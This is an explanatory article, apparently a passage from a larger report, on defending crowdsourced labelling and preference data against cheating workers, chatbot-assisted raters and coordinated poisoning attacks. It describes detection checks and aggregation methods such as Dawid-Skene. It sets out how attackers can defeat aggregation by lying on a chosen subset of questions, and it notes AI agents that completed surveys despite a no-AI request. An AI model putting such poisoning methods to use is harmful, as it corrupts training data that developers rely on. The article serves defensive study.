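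Thresholds also disadvantage honest newcomers, who must complete enough badly paid tasks to qualify for better-paid ones. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) examined how well the thresholds predicted the quality of work on two language tasks, and concluded that employers could ask less of newcomers and still collect good data.

### Attention checks

An attention check tests whether someone is reading, for example with an instruction to choose "strongly agree" or leave a box empty. It stops simple form-filling scripts and people who click at random. It misses workers who read the question but give a lazy answer, and malicious raters, who have good reason to read carefully.

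In Douglas and colleagues' survey, pass rates on easy checks differed little between platforms. On Mechanical Turk, 94% of respondents chose "strongly agree" when told to, 98% correctly multiplied three by four and 99% left a box empty as instructed, but only 26% met the survey's full standard. A harder check was to recall a colour mentioned in the consent form, which 76% of Mechanical Turk respondents did, compared with 99% on Prolific.

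Checks can also flag people who are answering carefully. Douglas and colleagues mention earlier research in which a check contained the statement "All my friends are aliens". One respondent reasoned that everybody is an alien if there is life elsewhere. An automatic filter would have removed this person even though they had thought about the statement.

### Gold questions and workers who compare notes

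Gold questions measure accuracy on the task itself, so they can catch a worker who reads carefully but has poor judgement. An employer can also insert them throughout a job, which makes it harder for a worker to pass once and then stop trying.

Gold questions suit preference data less well. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An honest contractor who matched the gold answers at that rate would fail the eight-out-of-ten test more than half the time. An employer can avoid this by using only comparisons with an obvious winner as gold questions, but then learns little about how a worker handles close ones.

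The main security weakness of gold questions is that employers reuse a small set of them, because good ones are expensive. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018) that workers can identify probable gold questions by sharing information about the questions they have seen. They extended this work in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), which combines simulations with an experiment on real workers.

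One simulation replayed 76,183 recorded judgements by 230 workers on a real job, in which 4.3% of the questions were gold. Once enough information had accumulated, the simulated workers needed to answer only about half the questions and still stayed above the 70% accuracy required to keep working. The simulation assumed that every worker cooperated and wanted to do as little as possible. Checco and colleagues estimated that the group would save almost no time if only one worker in ten took part.

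The real workers behaved much better than the simulated ones. Checco and colleagues recruited 244 people from 46 countries for a product-review task and marked the gold questions for some of them. Average accuracy rose from 79% to 87% when every gold question was marked. Workers spent longer on the marked questions but did no worse on the others. Workers who saw unreliable marks had results indistinguishable from those of workers who saw none.

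This is weak evidence that workers wouldn't exploit such knowledge, because the employer had openly provided the marks in a short experiment. The simulation shows that cooperating workers could cheat on a large scale, but nobody has measured how often they do.

Several of the countermeasures Checco and colleagues considered were expensive or had little effect. A larger gold set slowed the detection of gold questions in the simulations, but raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of the labels. Collecting more answers to each ordinary question helped little. Choosing the least-used gold question each time changed the simulated workers' accuracy by less than 2.5 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

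Checco and colleagues thought two other measures more promising but did not test them fully. An employer could continuously generate new gold questions, though this would take more design work. It could also keep good workers for longer, so that fewer people see the gold set. Long-serving workers also gain experience, but each supplies a larger share of the data, so an attacker who became one of them would supply more of it too.

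### Time, location and identity

A minimum completion time removes people who can't have read the questions. Douglas and colleagues set their three-minute limit by asking an assistant to finish the survey as fast as possible while still reading everything. On Prolific, 10% of respondents finished faster than that, as did about 17% on Mechanical Turk. The check misses anyone who leaves the page open while doing something else, and a strict limit wrongly excludes experienced workers who are quick.

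Screening by speed also misses people who use a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the median time was 607 seconds for suspected AI users and 372 seconds for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, and it gives no support for identifying AI users by their speed.

Location and device checks are meant to detect several accounts behind one connection, or a person who is not where they claim to be. They are among the few defences that directly target Sybil identities. In *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman traced a wave of poor data on Mechanical Turk to workers abroad who hid their location behind server farms (data centres that relay internet traffic). They reported high-quality data after blocking those connections. CloudResearch, which published the study, sells the blocking tool.

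AI data vendors go further by verifying workers' identities. TELUS Digital's *Fraud prevention best practices when crowdsourcing AI data* describes checking identity documents, using facial recognition with live video selfies, and repeating checks when an account's location changes. The company warns that qualification tests and gold questions may fail to catch people who imitate legitimate workers. It does not report how many impostors its own measures catch.

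Even a perfect identity check would only limit each person to one account. A verified expert can still skim or lie. Mistaken bans also harm honest workers.

### Checks that still work against AI

Passing a traditional attention check no longer shows that a respondent is human. Westwood's AI agent passed nearly all such checks, and even small, freely available models can pass them. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) found that three such models passed the checks embedded in a test survey in every run.

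Traditional checks still catch cruder cheating. In Prolific's study, 16% of responses from one supplier were suspect, and Retraction Watch identifies that supplier as Mechanical Turk. The suspect responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon of Prolific, who led the study, concluded that most of the suspect responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

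A comprehension question may also have caught some workers who used AI for only part of the job. Xu and Malkin asked survey respondents a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read. Leading chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think these workers may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. The question wouldn't catch an AI agent that completes the whole survey.

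Pasting was the clearest sign that someone had copied from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every written question. They also flagged anyone who admitted using AI. They had no independent record of who had used AI, so their figures don't give the true error rate of these rules.

Odd written questions also helped. About 80% of suspected AI users described the shape of a red ball as "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said it was round or a circle. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, compared with one of the other 153 respondents. A newer model may give different answers, so employers would need to keep changing the questions.

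Blocking copy and paste was less useful. With pasting blocked, 29% of the responses on Mechanical Turk were nonsense or bare words such as "yes", and another 14% lacked the typing records that the survey should have captured. Some of those workers may have disabled the block. Xu and Malkin therefore advise employers to allow pasting and record it.

They also tried three commercial browser agents in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused the survey in all 90 attempts. When the survey asked for answers without AI assistance, Anthropic's Claude refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent went ahead in seven of 30. Across all the tests, Claude and Perplexity completed 63 surveys and admitted using AI in 61. A direct question about AI use is therefore worth including, since it takes almost no effort to add. But it depends on how these companies built their products, and an attacker can use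 a different agent.

Other checks look for signs of automation in the browser rather than in the answers. Prolific launched one in February 2026. Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* describes the company's test, which used 125 people and five AI agents, each run 25 times. According to Retraction Watch, the check caught every agent run and wrongly flagged none of 124 human responses.

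That is a good result, but no errors in 124 responses is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%, and 25 runs of one agent are weak evidence of how well the check would detect another. Westwood objected that Prolific hadn't made the check available to outside researchers. CloudResearch claims perfect detection "under current conditions" for its own behavioural signals, and is promoting a $50,000 competition, run by MIT, to build an agent that can evade detection. Such an agent seems possible, since an expert-designed one evaded all of Zhang and colleagues' tests.

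Chatbot use is harder to detect in preference comparisons because the rater only clicks. A rater can read a chatbot's choice in another window or on a phone and select the same response without pasting anything or automating the browser. An employer could ask for a short written reason with some of the choices, which would again produce typing and pasting records but take more of the rater's time. Supervised work on a locked-down computer would be a stronger safeguard, but only a vendor with well-paid raters is likely to consider it worthwhile.

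### Expert review

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes expert review as the usual check on people who compare language-model responses. An expert judges a sample of the same comparisons, and the employer counts how often the expert and the worker agree. This can reveal factual mistakes and misunderstood instructions that an automatic check would miss.

Liu and colleagues argue that checking raters' answers against an expert's works poorly when careful people legitimately prefer different responses. Suppose 90% of careful people would choose response A in each comparison, and both the rater and the expert are typical of that group. They agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for both choosing A, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for both choosing B). A guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If raters must match the expert on at least ten of 13 comparisons, about 81% of careful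 raters pass, compared with only 5% of guessers.

If opinion is split 70 to 30, a careful rater agrees with the expert only 58% of the time. Telling that rater from a guesser with about the same reliability takes around 240 reviewed comparisons. Checking 40 contractors would therefore take 9,600 expert judgements, nearly a third of the 30,000-judgement budget in the earlier example. Liu and colleagues propose comparing each rater's answers with their own earlier ones instead.

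Expert review can help against a targeted attack because the employer can choose which records to check. In the poisoned dataset, 300 of the 500 egg-storage records were false. A random sample of ten records from the whole dataset would almost certainly miss the pattern. A sample of ten egg-storage records would contain about six false ones, but the employer would first need a reason to check that topic.

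## Combining several answers to the same question

Screening always lets some bad workers through, so an employer who needs accurate labels often pays several workers to answer each question and combines their answers. The simplest method is to count the answers and take the most common one. Better methods also estimate how much to trust each worker.

### Majority vote

Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

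- three right: 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.2048
- four right: 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.4096
- five right: 0.8⁵ = 0.3277

These add up to 94.2%. (The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which workers are right.)

Now suppose that two of the five are adversarial raters who are right only 20% of the time. The majority can still be right in three ways:

- All three honest workers are right, so the other two don't matter: 0.512.
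- Two honest workers are right, and so is at least one adversarial rater: 0.384 × 0.36 = 0.138.
- One honest worker is right, and so are both adversarial raters: 0.096 × 0.04 = 0.004.

The total is 65.4%, so two liars raise the error rate from about 6% to 35%.

An employer who knew which two were lying could discard their answers, and the majority of the remaining three would be right 89.6% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, reversing the liars' answers would be better and would restore the full 94.2%, because a person who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time. Reversal works less well with more than two options, because a wrong answer rules out only one of them.

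### How much each vote should count

If the employer knows how often each worker is right, a weighted vote does all this automatically. A worker with accuracy p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the worker is right.

| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

The employer adds up the weights of everyone who said "yes", subtracts the weights of everyone who said "no", and chooses "yes" if the result is positive. A spammer who guesses has a weight of zero, so their answer doesn't affect the result. A consistent liar has a negative weight, so a "yes" from that person counts as evidence for "no".

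Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, prove that no rule makes fewer errors than the weighted vote, provided that workers err independently and that yes and no are equally common as correct answers. In the five-worker example, the weighted vote has the same effect as reversing the two liars' answers, so 94.2% is the highest accuracy any rule could achieve with those answers.

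The employer usually doesn't know the accuracies, however, and measuring them with gold questions is expensive.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate observers' accuracies without any known answers in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They were concerned with patient records, in which observers make errors and the patient's true response may be unavailable.

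When an employer knows neither the right answers nor how accurate each worker is, Dawid and Skene's method can estimate both, because each can be estimated from the other. The method starts with a guess at the answers and uses it to estimate each worker's accuracy. It then uses those accuracies to revise the answers, and repeats the two steps.

A confusion matrix describes each worker, with a row for each true answer and a column for each answer the worker might give. Suppose a worker says yes to 90% of the questions whose true answer is yes, but also to 40% of those whose true answer is no. With yes listed first, the matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). A single accuracy figure would not show this worker's bias towards yes.

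The method has five steps:

1. Guess the answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and use them to fill in each worker's confusion matrix and the overall share of yes answers.
3. For each question, use the matrices to calculate how probable the workers' answers would be if the truth were yes, and if it were no. Multiply each figure by the share of questions with that answer. The two results, divided by their sum, are the new probabilities of yes and no.
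4. Fill in the matrices again. A question that is 81% likely to be a yes now counts as 0.81 of a yes and 0.19 of a no.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

In one round, an employer asks workers ten yes-or-no questions without knowing the answers. The true answer is yes for questions 1 to 5 and no for questions 6 to 10. Workers D and E usually lie.

| Questions | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
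|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | no | no | **no** |
| 6, 7, 9 | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| 10 | no | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The majority is wrong on question 5, where C made an honest mistake and gave the same answer as the liars. The majority vote therefore gives four yes answers and six no answers. Comparing each worker's answers with the majority's gives the estimates below. They include one imaginary answer in every cell of each matrix, so that no worker looks infallible after only ten questions.

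| Worker | Says yes when the majority does | Says no when the majority does |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| B | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.833 | 0.875 |
| D | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| E | 0.333 | 0.250 |

On question 5, A and B said yes and the other three said no. The share of yes answers is 0.4, so the calculation for each possible truth is:

- yes: 0.4 × 0.833 × 0.833 × 0.167 × 0.833 × 0.667 = 0.0257
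- no: 0.6 × 0.250 × 0.375 × 0.875 × 0.500 × 0.250 = 0.0062

The new probability of yes is 0.0257/(0.0257 + 0.0062), or 81%. The method now overturns the majority answer on the one question the majority got wrong and leaves the other nine answers unchanged. When it fills in the matrices again, A's score on "no" questions rises from 0.75 to 0.83 and E's falls from 0.25 to 0.17. A second round puts the probability of yes on question 5 at 97%.

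This is an example of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for problems with hidden information. Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure". Each round fits the answers at least as well as the last, but the method can settle on a solution that isn't the best. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that the quality of the result is hard to characterise in general.

### Does it beat a simple majority?

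The gain is usually small on real answers. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) and *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) compared the two methods on datasets with known answers. Both used the sentence and event datasets and got similar results.

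| Question | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two birds is in the photo? | 76% | 90% | Raykar and Yu |
| Is the headline positive or negative? | 80% | 86% | Raykar and Yu |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 92% | 93% | Raykar and Yu |
| Which event came first? | 94% | 94% | Raykar and Yu |
| Is the document relevant? (first set) | 74% | 70% | Jagabathula and colleagues |
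| Is the document relevant? (second set) | 64% | 67% | Jagabathula and colleagues |
| Is the tweet positive or negative? | 70% | 71% | Jagabathula and colleagues |

The number of answers per item probably explains some of this variation. All 39 workers labelled every bird photo, which gave Dawid-Skene plenty of evidence about each worker. The first set of documents, where it did worse than a simple majority, had only about three answers per item.

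Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority vote is larger when some workers lie, but the evidence comes from simulations. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve workers, two of them adversarial. With three answers per item, majority vote recovered 81.2% of the labels and Dawid-Skene 88.2%. With seven answers, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the two adversarial workers with mediocre ones roughly halved Dawid-Skene's lead, to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

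*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) corrupted the answers of up to half the workers in an existing dataset. Dawid-Skene did best when few workers were corrupted, but models that also estimate the difficulty of each item did better when many were. On questions with more than two options, the corrupted workers answered at random, as spammers do, rather than giving deliberately wrong answers.

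### When workers copy or change their behaviour

Dawid-Skene assumes that workers' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed, which fails when workers copy from the same source. Suppose three of five workers paste answers from the same chatbot and the other two work alone, and that the chatbot and the two independent workers are each right 80% of the time. The three copiers always agree with one another, so the method estimates that they are almost perfect. Each independent worker agrees with them only 68% of the time and gets an estimated accuracy of 68%. The final labels are therefore the chatbot's answers, which are right 80% of the time, but the method assigns them far higher confidence.

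The method also assumes that each worker behaves the same way throughout. An attacker who answers 99% of questions correctly and lies about the remaining 1%, all on one topic, gets a weight of ln(99), or 4.60. Three honest workers with 80% accuracy each have a combined weight of 4.16, so the attacker outvotes all three on that topic. A simple majority vote would have chosen the honest workers' answer.

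Honest workers can also cause problems if they know some subjects better than others. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) analyses a crowd in which one group understands only the first type of item and another group only the second. Majority voting's error falls exponentially fast in this case, while the error of Dawid-Skene can't fall faster than a polynomial in the number of items, which is much slower.

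The question also has to have a true answer. If 70% of careful people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other, Dawid-Skene treats the smaller group as less accurate. Jagabathula and colleagues define the true answer in subjective cases as the majority opinion.

### Honest or lying?

Even if errors are independent and behaviour is stable, the answers alone can't show whether most workers are honest or most are lying.

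Suppose A, B and C say yes, while D and E say no. Perhaps A, B and C are each right 80% of the time, and D and E are each right 20% of the time. The probability of these answers is then 0.8⁵ = 0.328 if the truth is yes, and 0.2⁵ = 0.0003 if it is no. If yes and no are equally common, the overall probability is the average of the two, 0.164.

Swapping the roles makes A, B and C the liars. The same set of answers then has a probability of 0.0003 if the truth is yes and 0.328 if it is no, so the average is again 0.164. The swap leaves the average unchanged for every possible set of answers. The two explanations therefore fit any dataset equally well, even though they give opposite labels to every question, and more data doesn't help to choose between them.

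Bonald and Combes give two conditions that together rule out this ambiguity. They measure reliability on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), so a worker with 80% accuracy scores 0.6.

The first condition is that at least three workers have a reliability other than zero. For any two workers, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of their reliabilities. If two workers agree 68% of the time, the product is 0.36, which could mean that both are right 80% of the time, or that one is always right and the other is right 68% of the time. A third worker with nonzero reliability adds two more products. Together, the three products determine the size of each reliability, but not whether the group as a whole is honest or lying.

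The second condition settles that by requiring the workers' reliabilities to add up to more than zero. Having more honest workers than liars doesn't guarantee this, because the sum also depends on how accurate each worker is. Three honest workers who are right 60% of the time have a total reliability of 0.6, while two liars who are always wrong have a total of −2. The sum is therefore −1.4, and a majority vote of the five is right only 21.6% of the time.

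A narrow margin also requires more data. Bonald and Combes prove that, other things being equal, the number of questions needed to tell honest workers from liars grows at least in proportion to (n − 4)/b², where n is the number of workers and b is a lower limit on their total reliability. Halving that margin, b, quadruples this lower bound on the number of questions.

Most software makes the choice implicitly. Starting from a majority vote favours the explanation in which most workers are honest. The version of Dawid-Skene in *SkillAggregation* (2024) has a similar effect because it starts by giving every rater a random accuracy between 50% and 100%.

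A safer approach is to add some trusted answers. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, starting the calculation from 400 human labels. It needed some outside information like this because the agreement between only two raters can't determine how accurate either one is.

### Scoring spammers

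An employer may also want to know which workers to stop paying. Accuracy is a poor guide if one answer is much more common than the other. If 90% of the true answers are yes, a worker who says yes 90% of the time without looking at the questions will be right 82% of the time.

Raykar and Yu propose a spammer score that corrects for this. The score is (α + β − 1)², where α is the proportion of the time a worker says yes when the true answer is yes, and β is the proportion of the time the worker says no when the true answer is no. Despite the name, a low score indicates a spammer. A worker who says yes 90% of the time without looking at the questions has α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, and scores 0. A perfect worker scores 1.

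The score doesn't separate liars from reliable workers, since a worker who is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question scores 0.36, and so does one who is right 20% of the time. This is intentional, because Raykar and Yu regard a liar's answers as useful once Dawid-Skene has reversed them. But Dawid-Skene reverses the liars' answers, rather than the reliable workers', only if there is a reliable majority.

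Their algorithm, SpEM, adds the score to Dawid-Skene. It applies a penalty that pulls each worker's estimated score towards zero, and uses the answers to set the strength of the penalty for each worker. The penalty shrinks for good workers and grows for spammers. When a worker's penalty passes a threshold, the algorithm removes that worker and estimates everything again.

Raykar and Yu tested SpEM in a simulation with five good workers, up to 100 spammers and 100 questions. It caught almost 90% of the spammers. A simple cut-off applied to the ordinary Dawid-Skene estimates caught about 40%, though Raykar and Yu acknowledge that they chose the cut-off by rule of thumb. SpEM's final labels were only slightly more accurate than those from Dawid-Skene, with the clearest gain when spammers made up more than 70% of the crowd. Both methods could cope with so many spammers because random answers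 largely cancel out, which would not happen with the same number of workers giving deliberately wrong answers.

SpEM removed 11 of the 39 workers in the bird dataset and between 1 and 12 in each of the other three real datasets. It improved accuracy over Dawid-Skene by at most one percentage point. Its main benefit is therefore financial, since the employer can get equally good labels from fewer people.

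Removing low-scoring workers causes problems when opinions legitimately differ. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) examined several methods that rank workers by reliability and drop the lowest, and found that this filtering distorts the distribution of labels.

### Reputation from disagreements

Jagabathula and colleagues wanted to detect workers whose behaviour doesn't fit any standard model. Their definition of an adversary covers anyone who doesn't answer as honest workers do, including a lazy worker who always says yes.

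The "soft-penalty" algorithm uses only questions on which workers disagree. If three workers say yes and two say no, each yes voter receives a penalty of 1/3 and each no voter a penalty of 1/2. A worker's reputation depends on their average penalty, and the employer removes the workers with the highest averages.

If there are no adversaries and honest workers are right more than half the time on average, Jagabathula and colleagues prove that more accurate workers have lower expected penalties. They then add adversaries who always say yes. Let q be the share of workers who are honest, μ their average accuracy and γ the share of questions whose true answer is yes. Honest workers have a lower expected penalty than adversaries exactly when both of these conditions hold:

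- qμ > 1/2
- [μ/(1 − μ)] × h(μ, q) > γ/(1 − γ)

Here h rises with the share of honest workers and also depends on the number of answers per question. The first condition means that if honest workers are right 80% of the time, more than 62.5% of the crowd must be honest. For a crowd that is 80% honest, with five answers per question, h is about 0.38, and the second condition fails when more than about 60% of the true answers are yes. A worker who always says yes then agrees with the majority so often that the algorithm penalises honest workers more heavily.

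Jagabathula and colleagues also bound how often the algorithm misses an adversary of this kind. With n workers who each answer l questions, and r answers per question, the expected share it misses is at most

l²r²/(n − 1) + exp(−2lε²/(1 − 1/r)²)

where ε has to be less than half the gap between the average penalties of adversaries and honest workers. In the same example, with yes and no equally common, that gap is only 0.025. The second term doesn't fall to 5% until each worker has answered about 6,000 questions, and the first term would then require more workers than there are people on Earth. The bound shows that the algorithm works in the limit, but it promises nothing about a job with a few hundred workers.

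### A few accounts that answer everything

An attacker who answers far more questions than anyone else can defeat these methods even when honest workers greatly outnumber the attacker's accounts. Suppose 1,000 honest workers each answer five of 1,000 questions, giving every question five correct answers. If six attacker accounts then answer every question wrongly, the wrong answer wins each vote six to five. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that Dawid-Skene also gets every label wrong if it starts from the majority vote. The soft-penalty algorithm fails too, because it penalises each honest worker 1/5 per question and each attacker account only 1/6.

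The "hard-penalty" algorithm is designed for this case. On each disputed question it gives one penalty to a single yes voter and one to a single no voter, spreading the penalties as evenly as it can over the whole job. In this example, the 1,000 honest workers get one penalty each, while the six attackers split another 1,000, or about 167 each. For each question, the algorithm then accepts the answer of the penalised worker with the lower total, who here is always the honest one.

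No method that relies only on the answers can prevent all the damage. Jagabathula and colleagues prove that if honest workers are always right and each question has r honest answers, k adversaries can always spoil at least ½⌊k/r⌋ labels, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 adversaries and five honest answers per question, that is ten labels. The adversaries copy the answering pattern of some honest workers but reverse the answers, so nobody can tell the two groups apart.

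The hard-penalty method also has an upper bound. Let d₁, d₂ and so on be the numbers of penalties that honest workers would receive if there were no adversaries, from largest to smallest. In calculating these, the algorithm penalises undisputed questions as well. If every question has at least one correct honest answer, k adversaries can spoil at most

d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂ₖ₊ₑ

labels, where e is the number of honest workers who make mistakes. In the example, e is zero and each d is 1, so six attackers can spoil at most 12 labels out of 1,000, however cleverly they answer. But if 100 of the honest workers make mistakes, the limit rises to at least 112. The guarantee is therefore strong only when nearly all honest workers are perfect, which is rarely true of crowdwork. An employer could get much of the same protection by limiting how many questions each account may answer, as long as the attacker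 can't open more accounts.

Jagabathula and colleagues tested both algorithms on five sets of real answers. They removed up to ten workers, then combined the remaining answers using six existing methods. Removing workers with the hard-penalty algorithm raised the accuracy of majority voting by an average of 3.7% and that of Dawid-Skene by 3.4%. The largest gain for Dawid-Skene was on the first set of documents, where accuracy rose from 70.2% to 81.2%.

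These figures are optimistic because, for each dataset, the researchers report the best result from removing between one and ten workers. They needed the true answers to identify that result, so an employer who lacks those answers couldn't do the same. Across all the numbers of workers they tried removing, the hard-penalty algorithm matched or improved accuracy in 70% of cases and reduced it in the rest. Many of the workers it removed nearly always gave the same answer or gave answers unrelated to the truth, and nothing shows that any of them intended harm.

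In a separate simulation, 30 of the 100 workers were adversaries who either guessed or always said yes. Of the ten workers the algorithms removed, 70% to 94% were adversaries or honest workers with an accuracy below 85%. About half the crowd met one of those descriptions, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

### Trusted answers when most raters are unreliable

A few trusted answers can remove the need to assume that most workers are reliable. In the five-worker example, one explanation of the data produces correct labels 94.2% of the time, and its mirror image does so 5.8% of the time. An employer who checks three random questions and picks the explanation that matches at least two of the answers will choose correctly 99% of the time.

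Real attackers can create many more than two explanations. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider raters who score items between 0 and 1. A share α of the raters is reliable, and α can be well below half. The others may know how the reliable raters behave, and they can work together and give any answers they like. The employer wants to find the top share β of the items and can rate a few items personally.

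Reliable raters broadly agree about which items are best, so they form one large group. If a fraction α of raters is reliable, at most 1/α separate groups can be that large, which means at most two when 40% are reliable. The employer can then use its own ratings to decide which group to believe.

Two raters will almost never have scored the same items, so the employer can't find the groups by comparing raters directly. Steinhardt and colleagues' algorithm instead fills in a table of the items each rater would probably put at the top. It looks for a table that matches the ratings but contains only a few distinct patterns of opinion. Each rater can favour only a limited number of items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top scores to half the items.

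With equal numbers of raters and items, their theorem requires at least this many ratings, up to constant factors:

- from each rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)
- from the employer: log(1/(αβε))/(βε²)

With probability at least 99%, the average quality of the chosen items is then at most ε below that of the true best. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, so an employer with a million raters doesn't have to check more items than one with a thousand.

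The required number of ratings is still large. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable, and the employer wants the best half of the items and will accept a loss of 0.2. Ignoring the theorem's unspecified constants, the employer has to rate about 160 items and each rater about 19,500. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the employer's number is close to the minimum but that each rater's could be much lower, about 57 under the formula they hope for.

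The general theorem also covers reliable raters who are noisy, harsh or lenient, but noise loosens the bound on the loss. If reliable raters match the employer's yes-or-no verdict only 60% of the time, the bound becomes 6ε. Keeping the loss to ε would then multiply the ratings required from each rater by 6⁴, or 1,296. The paper shows that a reliable minority can be enough in principle, but it includes no experiments, so it doesn't show that the algorithm works on a real crowd.

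*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that could in principle tolerate up to M − K² adversaries among M workers, where K is the number of possible answers. With 100 workers answering yes-or-no questions, it could tolerate 96 adversaries. But the method assumes that honest workers fit the Dawid-Skene model and that adversaries don't. This excludes simple attackers, such as one who independently gives the wrong answer 80% of the time, because they fit the model too.

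The easiest part of Steinhardt and colleagues' approach for an employer to adopt is checking a random sample after the work is finished. In their algorithm, the employer rates items only after everyone else has answered. Workers therefore can't recognise the test items while they work, as they might with gold questions that other workers have shared.

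## Coordinated attacks on aggregation

Under Dawid-Skene, a worker who answers most questions correctly can gain enough weight to outvote several honest workers on the remaining questions. Attackers who know this can exploit it with several accounts at once.

### Constant lies and occasional lies

Suppose five honest workers and two attackers answer every question in a long yes-or-no job. Each honest worker is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. Without the attackers, a majority vote would be right 94.2% of the time. If the attackers always give the wrong answer, the majority is right only when at least four honest workers are, which happens 73.7% of the time. Constant lying therefore works well against a majority vote.

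The attack fails against Dawid-Skene, which gives the attackers negative weights because they disagree with the majority on most questions. After a few rounds, it estimates their accuracy at close to zero and reverses their answers. Every label is then correct, which is a better result than without the attack.

Now suppose the attackers tell the truth on 90% of the questions and both lie on the other 10%. Measured against the majority vote, the attackers' estimated accuracy is 92% and the honest workers' is 80%. When votes are weighted by these estimates, the attackers win every targeted question on which at least one honest worker made a mistake. The method then counts those false answers as true when it estimates accuracy again, which raises the attackers' scores and lowers everyone else's. Two rounds later, the estimates are 98% for the attackers and 76% for the honest workers, and the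 attackers win even when all five honest workers disagree with them.

| Attackers' behaviour | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| Lie on every question | 73.7% of answers right | 100% right |
| Lie on a chosen 10% | 73.7% of targeted answers right | 0% right |

### A problem with two levels

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, worked out how an attacker could choose the lies systematically. They treat the attack as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is Dawid-Skene itself: given all the labels, honest and false, find the answers and worker reliabilities that fit them best. The outer problem belongs to the attacker, who picks the false labels that maximise

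(number of final answers changed) + λ × (sum of α + β over the attacker's accounts)

Here α and β are the accuracies that Dawid-Skene assigns to an account on questions whose true answers are yes and no, respectively. The weight λ sets how much the attacker values looking reliable compared with changing answers.

Each false label affects the estimated reliabilities, which in turn affect how many other answers the attacker can change, so the attacker can't solve the two problems separately. Miao and colleagues therefore alternate between refitting Dawid-Skene and adjusting the false labels until the labels stop changing. The attacker's accounts end up agreeing with honest workers where the aggregated answer is hard to change and giving false labels where it is close.

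They tested this by adding simulated attackers to three sets of real answers. In the first, 64 workers had judged whether 2,134 photographed smiles were genuine. When attackers made up 27% of the workforce, nearly half of the final answers changed. Attackers who answered randomly or always disagreed had only marginal effects. In a smaller attack on the same photographs, two accounts with 250 labels each changed more than 10% of the final answers.

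The other two datasets show the importance of redundancy. Workers had given about three answers to each question about whether two product listings matched, but 20 to each question about a tweet's sentiment. Even with attackers at 27%, the attack changed at most about 2% of the tweet labels.

However, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks* that an attack sometimes corrects an answer the honest workers had got wrong. Judging smiles is difficult, so some of the changed answers in that task were probably improvements.

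The main experiments also assume that the attacker can read every honest worker's answers before submitting any false ones. Miao and colleagues suggest that an attacker might intercept the honest answers on their way to the server. They also tested attackers who knew the honest answers to only some of the items (30% or more). The attack still beat the simpler strategies but did less damage when the attacker knew less.

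### Comparing aggregation methods under attack

Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight aggregation methods on the product and tweet datasets and some synthetic data, again with simulated attackers. The methods included majority voting, Dawid-Skene, a neural network and the two penalty algorithms of Jagabathula and colleagues.

When the attackers lied on every question, Dawid-Skene and the neural network were the most robust overall. Majority voting lost accuracy steadily as more attackers joined. Dawid-Skene and similar statistical models resisted small numbers of attackers, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up 40% to 50% of workers, as one would expect when the reliable majority disappears.

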